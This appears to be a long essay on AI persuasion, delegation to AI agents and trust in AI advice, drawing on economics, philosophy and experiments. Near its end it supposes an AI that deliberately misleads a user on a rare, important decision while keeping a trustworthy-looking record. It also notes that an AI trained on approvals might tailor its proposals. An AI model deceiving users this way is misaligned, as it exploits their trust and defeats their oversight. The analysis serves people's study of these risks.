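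If a definition of persuasion leaves out the persuader's aim, persuasion becomes hard to distinguish from informing. When a student asks an AI for the year of a treaty and believes the answer, a communication has changed her mind. If that counts as persuasion, so does nearly everything a chatbot does, and calling something persuasion no longer gives us a reason to worry about it.

One alternative is to look for the aim in a person. A campaign volunteer who reads from a script is persuading voters even if he has no views of his own, because the campaign that wrote the script wants their votes. An AI's aim could likewise come from the company that trained it or the customer who wrote its instructions. This account fits the companion chatbot well, since its maker wants users to keep returning, but it doesn't cover Lemoine, because nobody wanted him to believe what he did.

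Another approach is to look at how the system responds when its listener is unconvinced. A thermometer shows the same reading however much its owner doubts it, but a language model can respond to doubt by arguing. MIT Sloan describes a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried to check a model's suggestions for a business case. The more they challenged the model, the harder it defended its original answer. A system that keeps producing new arguments until people agree behaves as though it aims at agreement, whatever is happening inside it.

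By this standard, if the minister's AI recommends an evacuation once and accepts her refusal, it is closer to providing information than to persuading her. If it responds to her refusal with a stream of new considerations, it is trying to persuade her. The analyst's agent begins by doing a task, but becomes a persuader if he questions the comparison group and it starts defending its choice. People can apply this test to an actual system without settling whether AIs have intentions. However, it would miss an AI so convincing that nobody ever refused, and a system might defend an answer stubbornly simply because the answer is right.

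### Rational and manipulative persuasion

El-Sayed and colleagues also leave intent out of their definitions. They define persuasion as influence on a belief or action that a person can, at least in theory, resist, and distinguish it from coercion and exploitation. They divide persuasion into two kinds. An AI's output is *rationally persuasive* if it is likely to convince people by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is *manipulative* if it is likely to convince them by misrepresenting information or exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. Many real conversations mix the two, as when a fitness coach cites good medical evidence and also shames a client about his body.

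"Likely to convince" replaces the intention that O'Keefe's definition requires. This makes models easier to test, since their outputs are easier to examine than their motives, but it makes the minister's case hard to classify. Her AI's recommendation could count as trustworthy evidence, because advice from a source that is usually right about storms is a good reason to believe there is danger. It could also exploit a mental shortcut, if the AI earned its reputation by drafting speeches and arranging meetings rather than by forecasting storms. Accounts of manipulation differ on whether exploiting a shortcut counts as manipulation when there is no intention to mislead.

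The second division is between process harm and outcome harm. *Process harm* is damage to a person's autonomy or her ability to think for herself, caused by the way an AI persuades her. *Outcome harm* comes from what she then believes or does. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves some process harm, while rational persuasion involves none. Either can lead to outcome harm. For example, an AI might give a man excellent reasons to cook a child a nutritious meal when neither he nor the AI knows that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

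They concentrate on process harm partly because outcomes vary so much between people. Counting calories may help one user reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight, so a developer can't easily decide in advance whether encouraging it is harmful. In the minister's case, people could easily confuse a complaint about the outcome with a complaint about the process. If the evacuation causes a fatal road accident and the storm then turns away, she has suffered a bad outcome, but this doesn't show that the AI influenced her wrongly.

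Persuasion is rational only if the audience can follow the argument. Sound arguments in a language the listener doesn't speak, or in technical terms she can't understand, would be manipulation disguised as reasoning. An AI could therefore give the minister forty pages of correct hydrology and still fail to persuade her rationally.

### What clear persuasion looks like

Researchers can avoid these doubts about the aim by telling an AI to persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared how well AIs and human experts persuaded 6,923 people. In the experiments on political attitudes, each person rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Participants were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI.

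Randomly chosen members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, elite debaters by 8.3 and the AIs by about 13, all relative to a neutral chat about something else. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The freedom to refuse is especially clear in the donation experiment, because each participant could keep a £1 bonus or give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more on average than a control group, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

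These people were in almost the opposite position to the minister, who trusts her source but gets hardly any message from it. They had a long message from a stranger with no track record, so any persuasion had to come mostly from the content. The AIs averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. The slowed-down AI that coached debaters could match made only about 12.

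This is clearly persuasion, but it may not be rational persuasion. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the partner had lied or made things up. They were free to inspect the reasons and reject them, as Simon's definition requires, but few people can check 37 claims in 15 minutes.

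Beliefs about the source matter even when the content comes from the same kind of system. Tomaino found, for example, that people argue back less when they think their partner is an AI. In pilot studies, many participants described AI as unable to hold a genuine opinion. The usual account of credibility doesn't capture this effect, because the effect doesn't depend on people thinking the AI is an expert.

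The effects of a single conversation mostly fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AIs' effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision about donating. Whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase these effects is still unknown. Simon argues that outside the laboratory, the harder problem for a persuasive AI is getting people's attention. That problem is largely solved when someone already asks an assistant questions every day.

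## Delegation and the discretion it gives the AI

An AI must get someone's attention and agreement to persuade her, but it needs neither when it has the authority to act, as in the example of the bakery owner's payment company.

Economists analysed delegation long before anyone could delegate to software. They call the person who hands over a task the *principal* and the party who carries it out the *agent*. Difficulties arise when the agent knows more than the principal but has slightly different preferences. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the examples of chief executives who delegate to middle managers and politicians who delegate to policy advisers. The principal can benefit from the agent's knowledge only by giving him some discretion, which he can use to steer the decision toward his own preferences. The same problem arises with an AI that tends to favour some choices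 over others, even if it doesn't want anything.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. For example, the president of a country has formal authority over the whole executive branch but real authority over only a few of its decisions.

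A manager who approves a recommendation without checking it may have a better reason than laziness. Suppose she has to choose among several projects, at least one of which would be a disaster, and she has studied none of them. Her subordinate has studied them all and recommends the one he likes best. She can overrule him, but she might then pick the disastrous project, so she does better to approve his proposal as long as his aims are not too far from hers. He then has real authority over the choice, although the right to decide is still hers.

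In their model, a manager's right to overrule a subordinate can be worth very little. Say she looks into one proposal in ten, and his favourite project is worth on average 80% as much to her as her own favourite. When she looks, she gets her favourite, and otherwise she approves his. On average she gets 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 80%, or 82% of the value of her favourite. Letting him decide outright would get her 80%, so her final say gains her two percentage points, before counting the time she spends looking.

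Maya had formal authority over the four errands she approved with a tap, but perhaps no real authority over any of them. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that give subordinates more real authority, and both are common among people who use AI. The Anthropic employees with too little time to read everything their agents produce are overloaded, and the minister has to decide before the storm arrives. The shopper has gone further than any of them by letting her agent pay for the washing machine without asking, which gives it the right to decide as well.

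Most people seem reluctant to go that far, even when they have given up much of the real control. In the human part of *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of office work, participants with an AI assistant let it do most or all of the work on 96 of 173 workdays. Eighteen people caught a mistake in its work, and only two would trust an AI to do a day's work like this unchecked.

Aghion and Tirole borrow their starting point from the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1951 that a worker accepts a boss's orders only within a range, his "area of acceptance". Someone who delegates to an AI similarly accepts a range of results. The bakery owner would have objected to a payment company that charged her double or paid her a month late. Among the companies she would have accepted, the agent's leaning determined which one she got. The agent didn't have to change her beliefs, because they were already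 compatible with several outcomes.

### What a known lean costs

The owner might have objected if she had known about the bias. In the standard economic model, however, the principal knows the agent's bias exactly and may still be right to delegate.

Suppose the director of a charity has to decide what share of next year's budget to spend on fundraising. The best share, θ, lies between 0 and 1, and as far as she knows every value is equally likely. An AI agent has studied the accounts and knows θ, but it prefers to spend a larger share, θ + b. If the charity spends a share y, the director's loss is (y − θ)², so an error of 0.2 is four times as bad as an error of 0.1. The agent's loss is (y − θ − b)². The director knows that b is 0.1, but she doesn't know θ.

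If she decides without help, her best choice is 0.5, and her average loss is the variance of θ, 1/12 (about 0.083). If she lets the agent decide, it spends θ + 0.1, so she is off by exactly 0.1 whatever the accounts show, and her loss is 0.1² = 0.01.

The director does worse by asking the AI for advice than by delegating to it. If the AI reported θ + 0.1, she could subtract 0.1. An AI that foresaw this would report a higher figure, she would learn to subtract more, and she would soon learn nothing from exact figures. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that an adviser in this situation in effect reports only which of several intervals the state lies in. With b = 0.1, the AI can credibly tell her only whether θ is below or above 0.3. She then chooses the middle of the interval, 0.15 or 0.65.

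The AI has no reason to mislead her about this. At θ = 0.3 it would like her to spend 0.4, which is halfway between her two responses, and for any lower θ it prefers the lower response. An interval of width w adds w³/12 to her average loss, so with this advice her average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. The advice can't be finer because each interval must be 4b, or 0.4, wider than the one below it, and three such intervals don't fit between 0 and 1.

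The director therefore does better to delegate, even knowing that fundraising will get ten percentage points too much every time. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that a principal prefers delegating to a better-informed agent over communicating with him, unless their conflict of interest is large relative to her uncertainty.

She can improve on this by setting a limit. Ball and Gao credit Bengt Holmström with proving in 1977 that, under these assumptions, the best arrangement is to let the agent choose freely within an interval. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, found that an interval is also best under much more general conditions, if the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. In the charity's case, the best upper limit is 1 − b, or 0.9. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration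 and negotiation*, prove that she could not do better even with a randomized rule.

With this limit, the agent spends what it wants whenever θ is below 0.8, and above that it spends 0.9. The average of θ between 0.8 and 1 is also 0.9, so the limit is what the director would choose herself if she knew only that θ was in that range. Her loss is b² when θ is below 0.8, which is a share 1 − 2b of cases, and the remaining cases add 2b³/3 to her average loss. Her average loss is therefore b² − 4b³/3, or about 0.0087.

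| Arrangement | Director's average loss | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She decides alone | 1/12 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| She decides on the agent's advice | 1/48 + b², for b between 1/12 and 1/4 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| The agent decides | b² | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| The agent decides, up to 1 − b | b² − 4b³/3 | 0.0087 | 0.054 |

With b = 0.3, full delegation is worse for the director than deciding alone. Advice is worthless, because the agent can't credibly report even which of two intervals θ is in. Delegation with a limit of 0.7 still beats both full delegation and deciding alone, although the agent now gets its way only when θ is below 0.4. So the director can gain from giving the agent some discretion even when the agent's lean is large enough to make unlimited discretion a mistake.

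Advising and acting also affect average spending differently, which the losses alone don't show. With b = 0.1, a director who takes advice spends 0.15 three times in ten and 0.65 seven times in ten, which averages 0.5, the same as she would spend alone. The adviser's lean makes her decisions less accurate, but it doesn't raise her average spending because she allows for it. An agent with full authority raises the average to 0.6, and one with the limit raises it to 0.58, both without changing her mind about anything. If she looks at the spending afterwards, she can work out the correct θ by subtracting 0.1, at least when the limit didn't bind.

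Some of the assumptions fit AI systems badly. An AI's lean may be a fixed habit rather than a strategy. If it adds 0.1 whether or not anyone corrects for it, the director can ask for a figure, subtract 0.1 and lose nothing, so advice would be better than delegation. This works only for leans she can measure on a scale, so it wouldn't help with a choice of payment company.

The agent in the model also knows θ from the start, but a real agent may have to find it out. Ball and Gao show that the principal can then benefit from forbidding the decision an agent would make if he had learned nothing, because this makes guessing less attractive to him. A shopper who suspected her agent of buying the best-selling machine without reading any reviews could rule that machine out. Under certain assumptions about the effort research takes, the principal even prefers an agent with a small bias to one with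 none, because she loses less by discouraging him from guessing. Deimen and Szalay (2017) identify situations in which an expert who chooses what to learn is more useful as an adviser than as a delegate, contrary to the result for the charity.

Approval buttons raise a related problem. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme, so Maya's tap may have a drawback as a safeguard. This probably matters less for an AI that makes the same proposals whether or not it expects a refusal, but an AI whose training rewarded it for getting approvals might well adapt its proposals.

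### Restricting discretion and restricting information

*Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) proves a theorem that might seem to show that delegation and persuasion are the same thing. In the paper, a principal wants to steer a biased agent. She either limits what he may do when he already knows the facts, which is delegation, or limits what he learns when he may do as he likes, which is persuasion. For example, a school can't tell employers whom to hire, but it can limit what they learn by reporting grades instead of exact marks. In both problems, giving the agent more freedom or information lets him make better use of the facts but leaves the principal with less control over him.

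They prove that the delegation and persuasion problems are generally equivalent, so solving one solves the other. In both, the principal picks a set of points between 0 and 1. In the delegation problem these are the decisions she permits, and in the persuasion problem they are boundaries between the states the agent can tell apart, like the boundaries between grades. Translating one problem into the other swaps the roles of decisions and states. The version published in *Econometrica* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2025) limits the general result to monotone rules, such as disclosure rules that group only neighbouring states, as grades do.

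The translation also changes the payoffs, so the two methods affect the same agent differently. Suppose an agent wants his decision to match the state. If the principal tells him only whether the state is above 1/3, he chooses 1/6 or 2/3, the midpoints of the two intervals. If she lets him see the exact state but permits only those two decisions, he switches between them at 5/12, their midpoint. When the state is 0.4, he chooses 2/3 under the first arrangement and 1/6 under the second.

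Who sets the limits matters more to the question of whether users are persuaded. In both problems the principal does, and a shopper who delegates to an AI is the principal. She limits the agent's discretion by setting a maximum price. In the corresponding persuasion problem, she would limit the agent's information, perhaps by hiding brand names from it. If the AI instead talks her into buying a tumble dryer as well, it is controlling her information. The theorem doesn't connect this with her decision to delegate, because she and the AI have swapped roles. In slides from 2018, Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk call delegation and persuasion two "instruments of influence", but both belong to the principal, so in their sense delegating is a way for the user to influence the AI.

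The theorem could apply to an AI that set out to steer its user. Such an AI could show Maya only two of the available flights, or show her all of them but be selective about what it said of each. The AI would be the principal in both cases, and limiting her options would be as much a way of controlling her as controlling what she learned. But Maya would still make the final choice, whereas she hands that choice over when she delegates to the AI.

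### What shopping agents buy

The shopper set a maximum price and left everything else to her agent. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested what AI models do with this much discretion. The researchers built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, in categories including washing machines, staplers and fitness watches. The instructions said that the buyer had no particular requirements and that the model should use its "best judgment". They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges to tell what caused the models' choices.

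The product a buyer got depended on which model she used. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Some brands of stapler never sold. All three models preferred products that were cheaper, better rated and more widely reviewed, as a shopper would hope, but they also preferred products in the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product up from the bottom row offset roughly a doubling of its price. For a product that a model would otherwise buy 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" badge raised the rate to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, and a "Sponsored" tag lowered it to 8% or 9%.

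Newer models have replaced these and may have quite different leans. Even within the study, the preference switched from the bottom row to the top one when the official release of Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced a preview version. The charity director could delegate sensibly because she knew b. Randomised tests like these can estimate a shopping agent's lean, but an update may make the estimate wrong without the shopper noticing.

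Her price limit works like the limit on the fundraising budget, and protects her against an agent that favours expensive machines. It does little against an agent that favours products in the top row. Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced its effect. When the instructions also told them to put price first, they became more sensitive to price and gave the "Overall Pick" badge less weight, but position still mattered. Allouah and colleagues think that removing this bias will probably require redesigning shops or agents. One option is to limit what the agent sees, for example by shuffling the products and removing their badges. Shuffling wouldn't guarantee a good choice in any given purchase, but it would stop sellers from profiting from a permanent place in the top row.

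In such a purchase, a seller may still persuade the AI through a product description that the shopper never reads. The researchers asked another model to rewrite one product's description to make the buying agent more likely to choose it, without inventing features. This made no clear difference in three-quarters of the combinations of product category and model, but in the rest sales rose sharply, in one case by nearly 24 percentage points.

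### Reviewing delegated work

A shopper can at least see whether the machine washes clothes, but the analyst has to judge a report whose faults may not be visible. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave a job like the analyst's to 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model to predict which employees would leave, with the help of a coding agent.

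The data did not record who had left, as the written brief pointed out, so someone had to construct a stand-in for that information. By default, the agent built the stand-in from the same variables it then used as predictors. The resulting model looks about 90% accurate or better but provides no real evidence about who will leave. Of the fifteen people who submitted a trained model, eleven submitted one with this flaw, and none of the eleven noticed it.

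People who stayed more involved understood their work better but finished less of it. Those who left the implementation to the agent completed an average of 68% of the task's requirements, compared with 27% for those who steered it by hand. The employer's original version of the task allowed several days, so the shorter time limit probably exaggerated this trade-off.

Ma and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that people who delegated more were more likely to submit invalid work. Average validity scores were 52% for those who delegated the implementation and 62% for those who steered, but both the gap and the groups were small. The researchers describe their findings as a source of hypotheses to test.

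They sum up one difference between the participants as "experts decide, novices approve", which is close to Aghion and Tirole's distinction. One designer rated himself as leading when he works with AI. During the session he sent the agent two prompts, one that pasted in the whole brief and asked for a plan, and another that asked whether the result met the requirements. He handed in a complete notebook but could not explain how its model worked. Although he had formal authority over every choice in the notebook, the agent made nearly all of them.

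The flaw in those eleven models was a plain mistake rather than a lean toward one defensible option, because using the same variables twice isn't defensible. It also undermines the case for approving whatever a better-informed agent proposes, since the agent's proposal here was bad. Still, reviewers who miss an error that makes the work worthless are unlikely to catch a lean, because a lean involves no error they could find.

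### Whether an accepted lean influences the user

The charity director knows about her agent's lean, limits it and gets the result she expected. It is unclear whether the agent has influenced her or only the budget. The same question arises when a couple hires a caterer they know prefers fish, and he serves their guests fish. One could say that he influenced the dinner but not the couple, since they treated his taste as a known drawback, like his price, and hired him anyway.

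However, influence can also be a difference to what someone *brings about*. The couple brought about a fish dinner, and they would have brought about a lamb dinner if their caterer had preferred lamb. Anyone who says that the caterer influenced only the dinner has to treat it as entirely his doing. That is hard to maintain when the person who delegates has to answer for the result, as the director does when she defends the fundraising budget to her trustees and the analyst does when he signs his report. If the budget and the report are their doing, then the agent's preferences made a difference to what they did.

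The lean didn't necessarily affect the director's judgment. She compared her options and correctly concluded that the agent's knowledge justified accepting an extra ten percentage points. She has little ground to complain about the influence because she accepted it, but the influence still exists.

The shopper accepted less than the director did. She agreed to let an agent choose for her, without knowing that it might give a place in the top row as much weight as a halving of the price. Arguably she still accepted the risk of some bias, just as anyone who hires a decorator expects him to have tastes of his own. This is plausible if the bias only decides between two machines she would have liked equally, but much less so if it leads her to pay considerably more for the same quality.

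Even a lean that every user knows and accepts can have a combined effect that none of them agreed to. Because the director's loss is the square of the error, a shift of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to her loss, and ten thousand other charities could reasonably accept the same terms. If they all used the same agent without a limit, average spending on fundraising would rise from 50% of their budgets to 60%, even though each director had agreed only to the increase at her own charity. If human managers made these decisions instead, their leans would partly cancel out.

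## Trust and deference to a better-informed source

The minister who orders an evacuation on an AI's advice knows only that the AI has usually been right, whereas the charity director knew how far her agent's preferences differed from her own. The minister still relies on the AI, but philosophers disagree about whether she could also trust it, and about whether someone in her position should let a better-informed source replace her own judgment.

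### Reliance and trust

Most philosophers think of trust as reliance plus something more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains that a person can rely on something happening just by making plans that assume it will, even if she has doubts.

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) shaped the later debate about what trust adds to reliance. People can't guard everything they care about, so they have to leave some of it in the care of others, who may then harm it. Baier thought that trusting someone brings a risk of betrayal, whereas merely relying on them risks only disappointment. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, illustrates this with a lecturer who leaves for class when she sees a colleague walk past her door, as he does at five to twelve every day. If he stays at home one day, she may be late, but she has no complaint against him. If he had promised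 to knock and then didn't, she could feel betrayed.

On Baier's account, the lecturer who trusts her colleague counts on his goodwill. Critics replied that trust doesn't require relying on goodwill, because a patient can trust a doctor's professionalism without supposing that the doctor cares about him. Relying on goodwill isn't enough for trust either, since a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her.

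Katherine Hawley's 2014 account of trust does not require goodwill. To trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and to rely on her to meet it, whatever her motive. In Hawley's example, a man comes to rely on his partner to cook dinner every night. She has never committed herself to this, so he has no reason to feel betrayed if she doesn't cook one night. Commitments can be implicit or come with a job, so the account covers trust in a doctor. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a harder case for this account, from Andrew Kirton. A sailor struggling in the water trusted his rescuers to ignore their commitment to save officers first, because the officers were fairly safe on lifeboats. He felt betrayed when the rescuers saved the officers first anyway.

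Nguyen describes a form of trust that requires neither goodwill nor commitment. Trusting something means having an attitude of not questioning that it will do its job. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept immediately that it will work and to deflect doubts about whether it will. A beginner halfway up a climbing wall relies on her rope to keep her alive, but she keeps worrying about it and so doesn't yet trust it. An experienced climber trusts the rope because she has stopped thinking about it. Strong evidence can still make her reconsider, but she needs more evidence to reopen the question than she would need to change her mind if she were already considering it.

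### Whether anyone can trust an AI

On one view, the minister can rely on her AI but can't trust it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones, who wrote in 1996 that "machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". Jones's reason was that only things with wills can have goodwill. If the AI gets the storm wrong, the minister may be furious with the company that made it, but on this view the AI hasn't betrayed her, just as a broken river gauge wouldn't have.

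Jones's wording doesn't rule out artificial agents, though, and she was willing to say that firms and government bodies have wills. Her view therefore excludes AI systems only if they count as machinery. A system that makes plans and writes to people on its own initiative is less obviously machinery than a gauge, although this doesn't show that it has goodwill.

Whether Hawley's account applies to an AI depends on whether the AI can have commitments. A model may write that it will check every source before reporting back, which would be a commitment if a colleague wrote it. Anyone who doubts that a model can commit itself can attribute the commitment to the company that sells it. Sanford Goldberg similarly thinks that people who feel let down by a device are really holding its designers to account. Nguyen replies that designers often don't understand the machine-learning systems they build.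 He adds that a climber with an old rope wants to know whether it will still hold after years of use, which the manufacturer's good intentions don't guarantee. The minister could likewise think well of an AI company and still doubt its model's flood forecasts.

Nguyen's own account is the easiest to apply to AI, because it requires no will or commitment in the thing a person trusts. In one of his examples, someone who trusts Google Search lets the order of the results direct her attention almost as if the search engine were part of her own thinking. The minister trusts her AI in this sense if it never occurs to her to doubt its recommendation. If she wonders whether the recommendation is sound but acts on it for lack of time, she relies on the AI without trusting it. She gives the same order either way, but if she has doubts, she might still telephone the river authority.

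### Letting another's judgment replace one's own

Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) is about beliefs that people hold based on evidence that only others have. He described a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone and many of whom would not have known how their co-authors arrived at a particular number. Hardwig concluded that a person can have good reason to believe something because she has good reason to think that an expert has good reason to believe it. He also thought that it is sometimes irrational to insist on thinking for oneself.

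Joseph Raz made a stronger claim in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), that an authority's directive replaces a person's own reasons instead of being added to them. He called this *pre-emption*. For example, when two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, he decides it by considering the reasons on each side. Once he has ruled, they can't weigh his ruling against those reasons, or there would have been no point in asking him. Roughly, Raz thought an authority was legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following it than by working things out for themselves.

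In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski extended pre-emption from action to belief. Suppose a patient has read about her symptoms and suspects one illness, but a specialist diagnoses another. If she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the specialist than by working it out herself, his belief gives her a reason that replaces her own. She may still remember what she read, but she no longer uses it to decide what is wrong with her.

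Pre-emption gives an AI the most influence it could have over a single judgment. When the minister lets her AI's advice replace her own reasons, she also acts on any slight bias in that advice. If she weighed the advice against her reasons instead, a slight bias might not be enough to change her decision.

### What a good track record justifies

Arithmetic supports pre-emption. Suppose a user faces a long series of yes-or-no decisions and gets 60% of them right on her own, while her AI gets 90% right. If she always defers, she is right 90% of the time. If she replaces a random fifth of the AI's answers with her own, she is right 84% of the time (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60%).

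If her mistakes and the AI's are independent, they disagree on about 42% of decisions. The AI is right in 36% of all decisions and she is right in 6%, so the AI is right in six out of seven disagreements. Overriding it whenever she disagrees would therefore usually be a mistake. Overriding helps only if she can identify decisions on which she does better than the AI. Suppose she can recognise a tenth of decisions, perhaps those about her own family, on which she is right 60% of the time and the AI 40%. If she makes those herself and defers on the rest, her overall accuracy rises from 90% to 92%.

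Jennifer Lackey objects that people who defer completely have no defence against a bad authority. Suppose a woman regards a preacher as an authority on morals, and he tells her that some cruelty is permissible. If she defers completely, his view replaces her own reasons, including her moral convictions, so she can't use them to reject it. Lackey would rather treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are evidence to weigh along with everything else.

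Zagzebski can reply that the woman decided for herself that the preacher was an authority, and can change her mind. This helps only if the woman may still use her convictions to judge him. A defender of pre-emption can allow this by saying that she sets her convictions aside when deciding whether the cruelty is permissible, but not when deciding whether the preacher is worth listening to. In practice the two questions may be hard to separate. Thomas Grundmann is stricter, and argues that a layperson usually has poor grounds for rejecting an expert's claim just because it sounds outrageous. This is plausible in physics, where many true claims sound absurd to outsiders, but less so in morals.

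Neither reply helps much against a bad authority whose claims sound reasonable. Suppose the AI deliberately misleads the user on one decision in a hundred and is otherwise right 90% of the time, as before. It is still right in about 89% of cases (0.99 × 90%), so she would be unlikely to detect the deception even from a long record. Over a thousand decisions, she should expect 109 mistakes from this AI and 100 from an honest one, but an honest AI's total could easily vary by nine or ten through chance.

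The figure of 89% also treats all decisions as equally important, and an AI that set out to mislead her would probably choose an important one. Suppose one of the hundred decisions matters as much as the other 99 together, and the AI misleads her on that one. If decisions are weighted by importance, she scores 45% by always deferring, compared with 60% if she ignores the AI.

She may still do better to defer to the AI on the important decision. If *p* is the probability that the AI would mislead her about it, deferring gives her a 90% × (1 − *p*) chance of being right, which is better than her own 60% as long as *p* is below one third. But she can learn almost nothing about *p* from the AI's record, because an AI waiting to mislead her on the important decision would have built up much the same record as an honest one.

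For the minister, *p* is probably well below a third. She has no reason to think that her AI would gain from emptying a town, and a needless evacuation usually does less harm than failing to evacuate when necessary. She is therefore probably right to give the order, but her justification requires some grounds for thinking that the AI isn't trying to deceive her, as well as its record.

She has no time to review the AI's reasoning, but she could ask the river authority whether the water is rising. That small check could help her more than another hundred good answers from the AI on routine matters. It would protect her against a deceptive AI as long as the AI didn't control the authority's reply. In the politician's case, the AI controlled much of what she heard about her adviser.

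### How people defer in experiments

The arithmetic assumes that the user knows how accurate the AI is, but people have to estimate this. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment on how they do so. The experiment was preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. They gave 240 US adults three tasks with the same simulated assistant: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. Each participant did ten rounds of each task, for a total of 7,200 rounds across all participants. In every round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

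The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. They chose these rates to make the tasks clearly different, not to match a real model.

Participants carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. Those who rated its accuracy ten points higher at the end of one task rated it about three points higher at the start of the next, before seeing it do anything there. Once the researchers accounted for these beliefs, the AI's actual accuracy in the earlier task made no detectable difference.

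Within each task, people learned from the results, but on average they moved their estimates about half as far as required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. To apply the rule, Biswas and colleagues needed to know how firmly each person held her initial estimate, so they asked what she would believe after one more correct answer and after one more mistake. They treated her estimate as if it came from a number of earlier answers. For example, someone who starts at 60%, with as much confidence as if she had already seen nine answers, should rise by (1 − 0.6)/(9 + 1), or four percentage points, after a correct answer.

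People who thought the AI was more accurate delegated more. Among people with the same opinion of the AI, those who were more confident in themselves delegated less.

Biswas and colleagues assume that a rational person would judge an AI afresh on each new task. This seems too strict, since a real system's skill at one task is often some evidence of its skill at another. But carrying trust over from one task to another could mislead a minister whose AI writes excellent speeches and is mediocre at forecasting storms. She would also find it harder to correct her opinion than the participants did. They saw the right answer after every round, whereas evacuations are rare and it is often unclear afterwards whether one was necessary.

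These participants decided whether to defer before seeing the AI's answer, whereas those in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) could read the answer and then reject it. The three preregistered experiments had 1,372 participants and used questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an older model. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others, always with a short explanation.

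In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the questions, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

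The second experiment put some participants under time pressure, like the minister facing the storm. With 30 seconds per question, people who used the chatbot at least twice answered 71.3% of questions correctly when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. In the third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group.

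Shaw and Nave call this pattern *cognitive surrender*. A person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, and it overrides their own intuition and reasoning. They contrast this with *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands over part of a task but stays in charge of the reasoning, as when using a calculator. Across the three experiments, Shaw and Nave count 73.2% of responses as surrender when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong.

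However, they infer surrender from a participant's answer, without observing how much she checked. Someone who studied the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing counts as surrendering, although it would be more natural to say the chatbot persuaded her. Many participants would also have made the same mistakes unaided, since people without the chatbot got more than half of the questions wrong. In the first experiment, access to wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 points overall, and people consulted the chatbot on 53% of those questions. If the chatbot had no effect when people didn't consult it, its wrong answers lowered their accuracy by about 27 points when they did. That is a large effect, but smaller than one might assume from the 80% of wrong answers that they followed.

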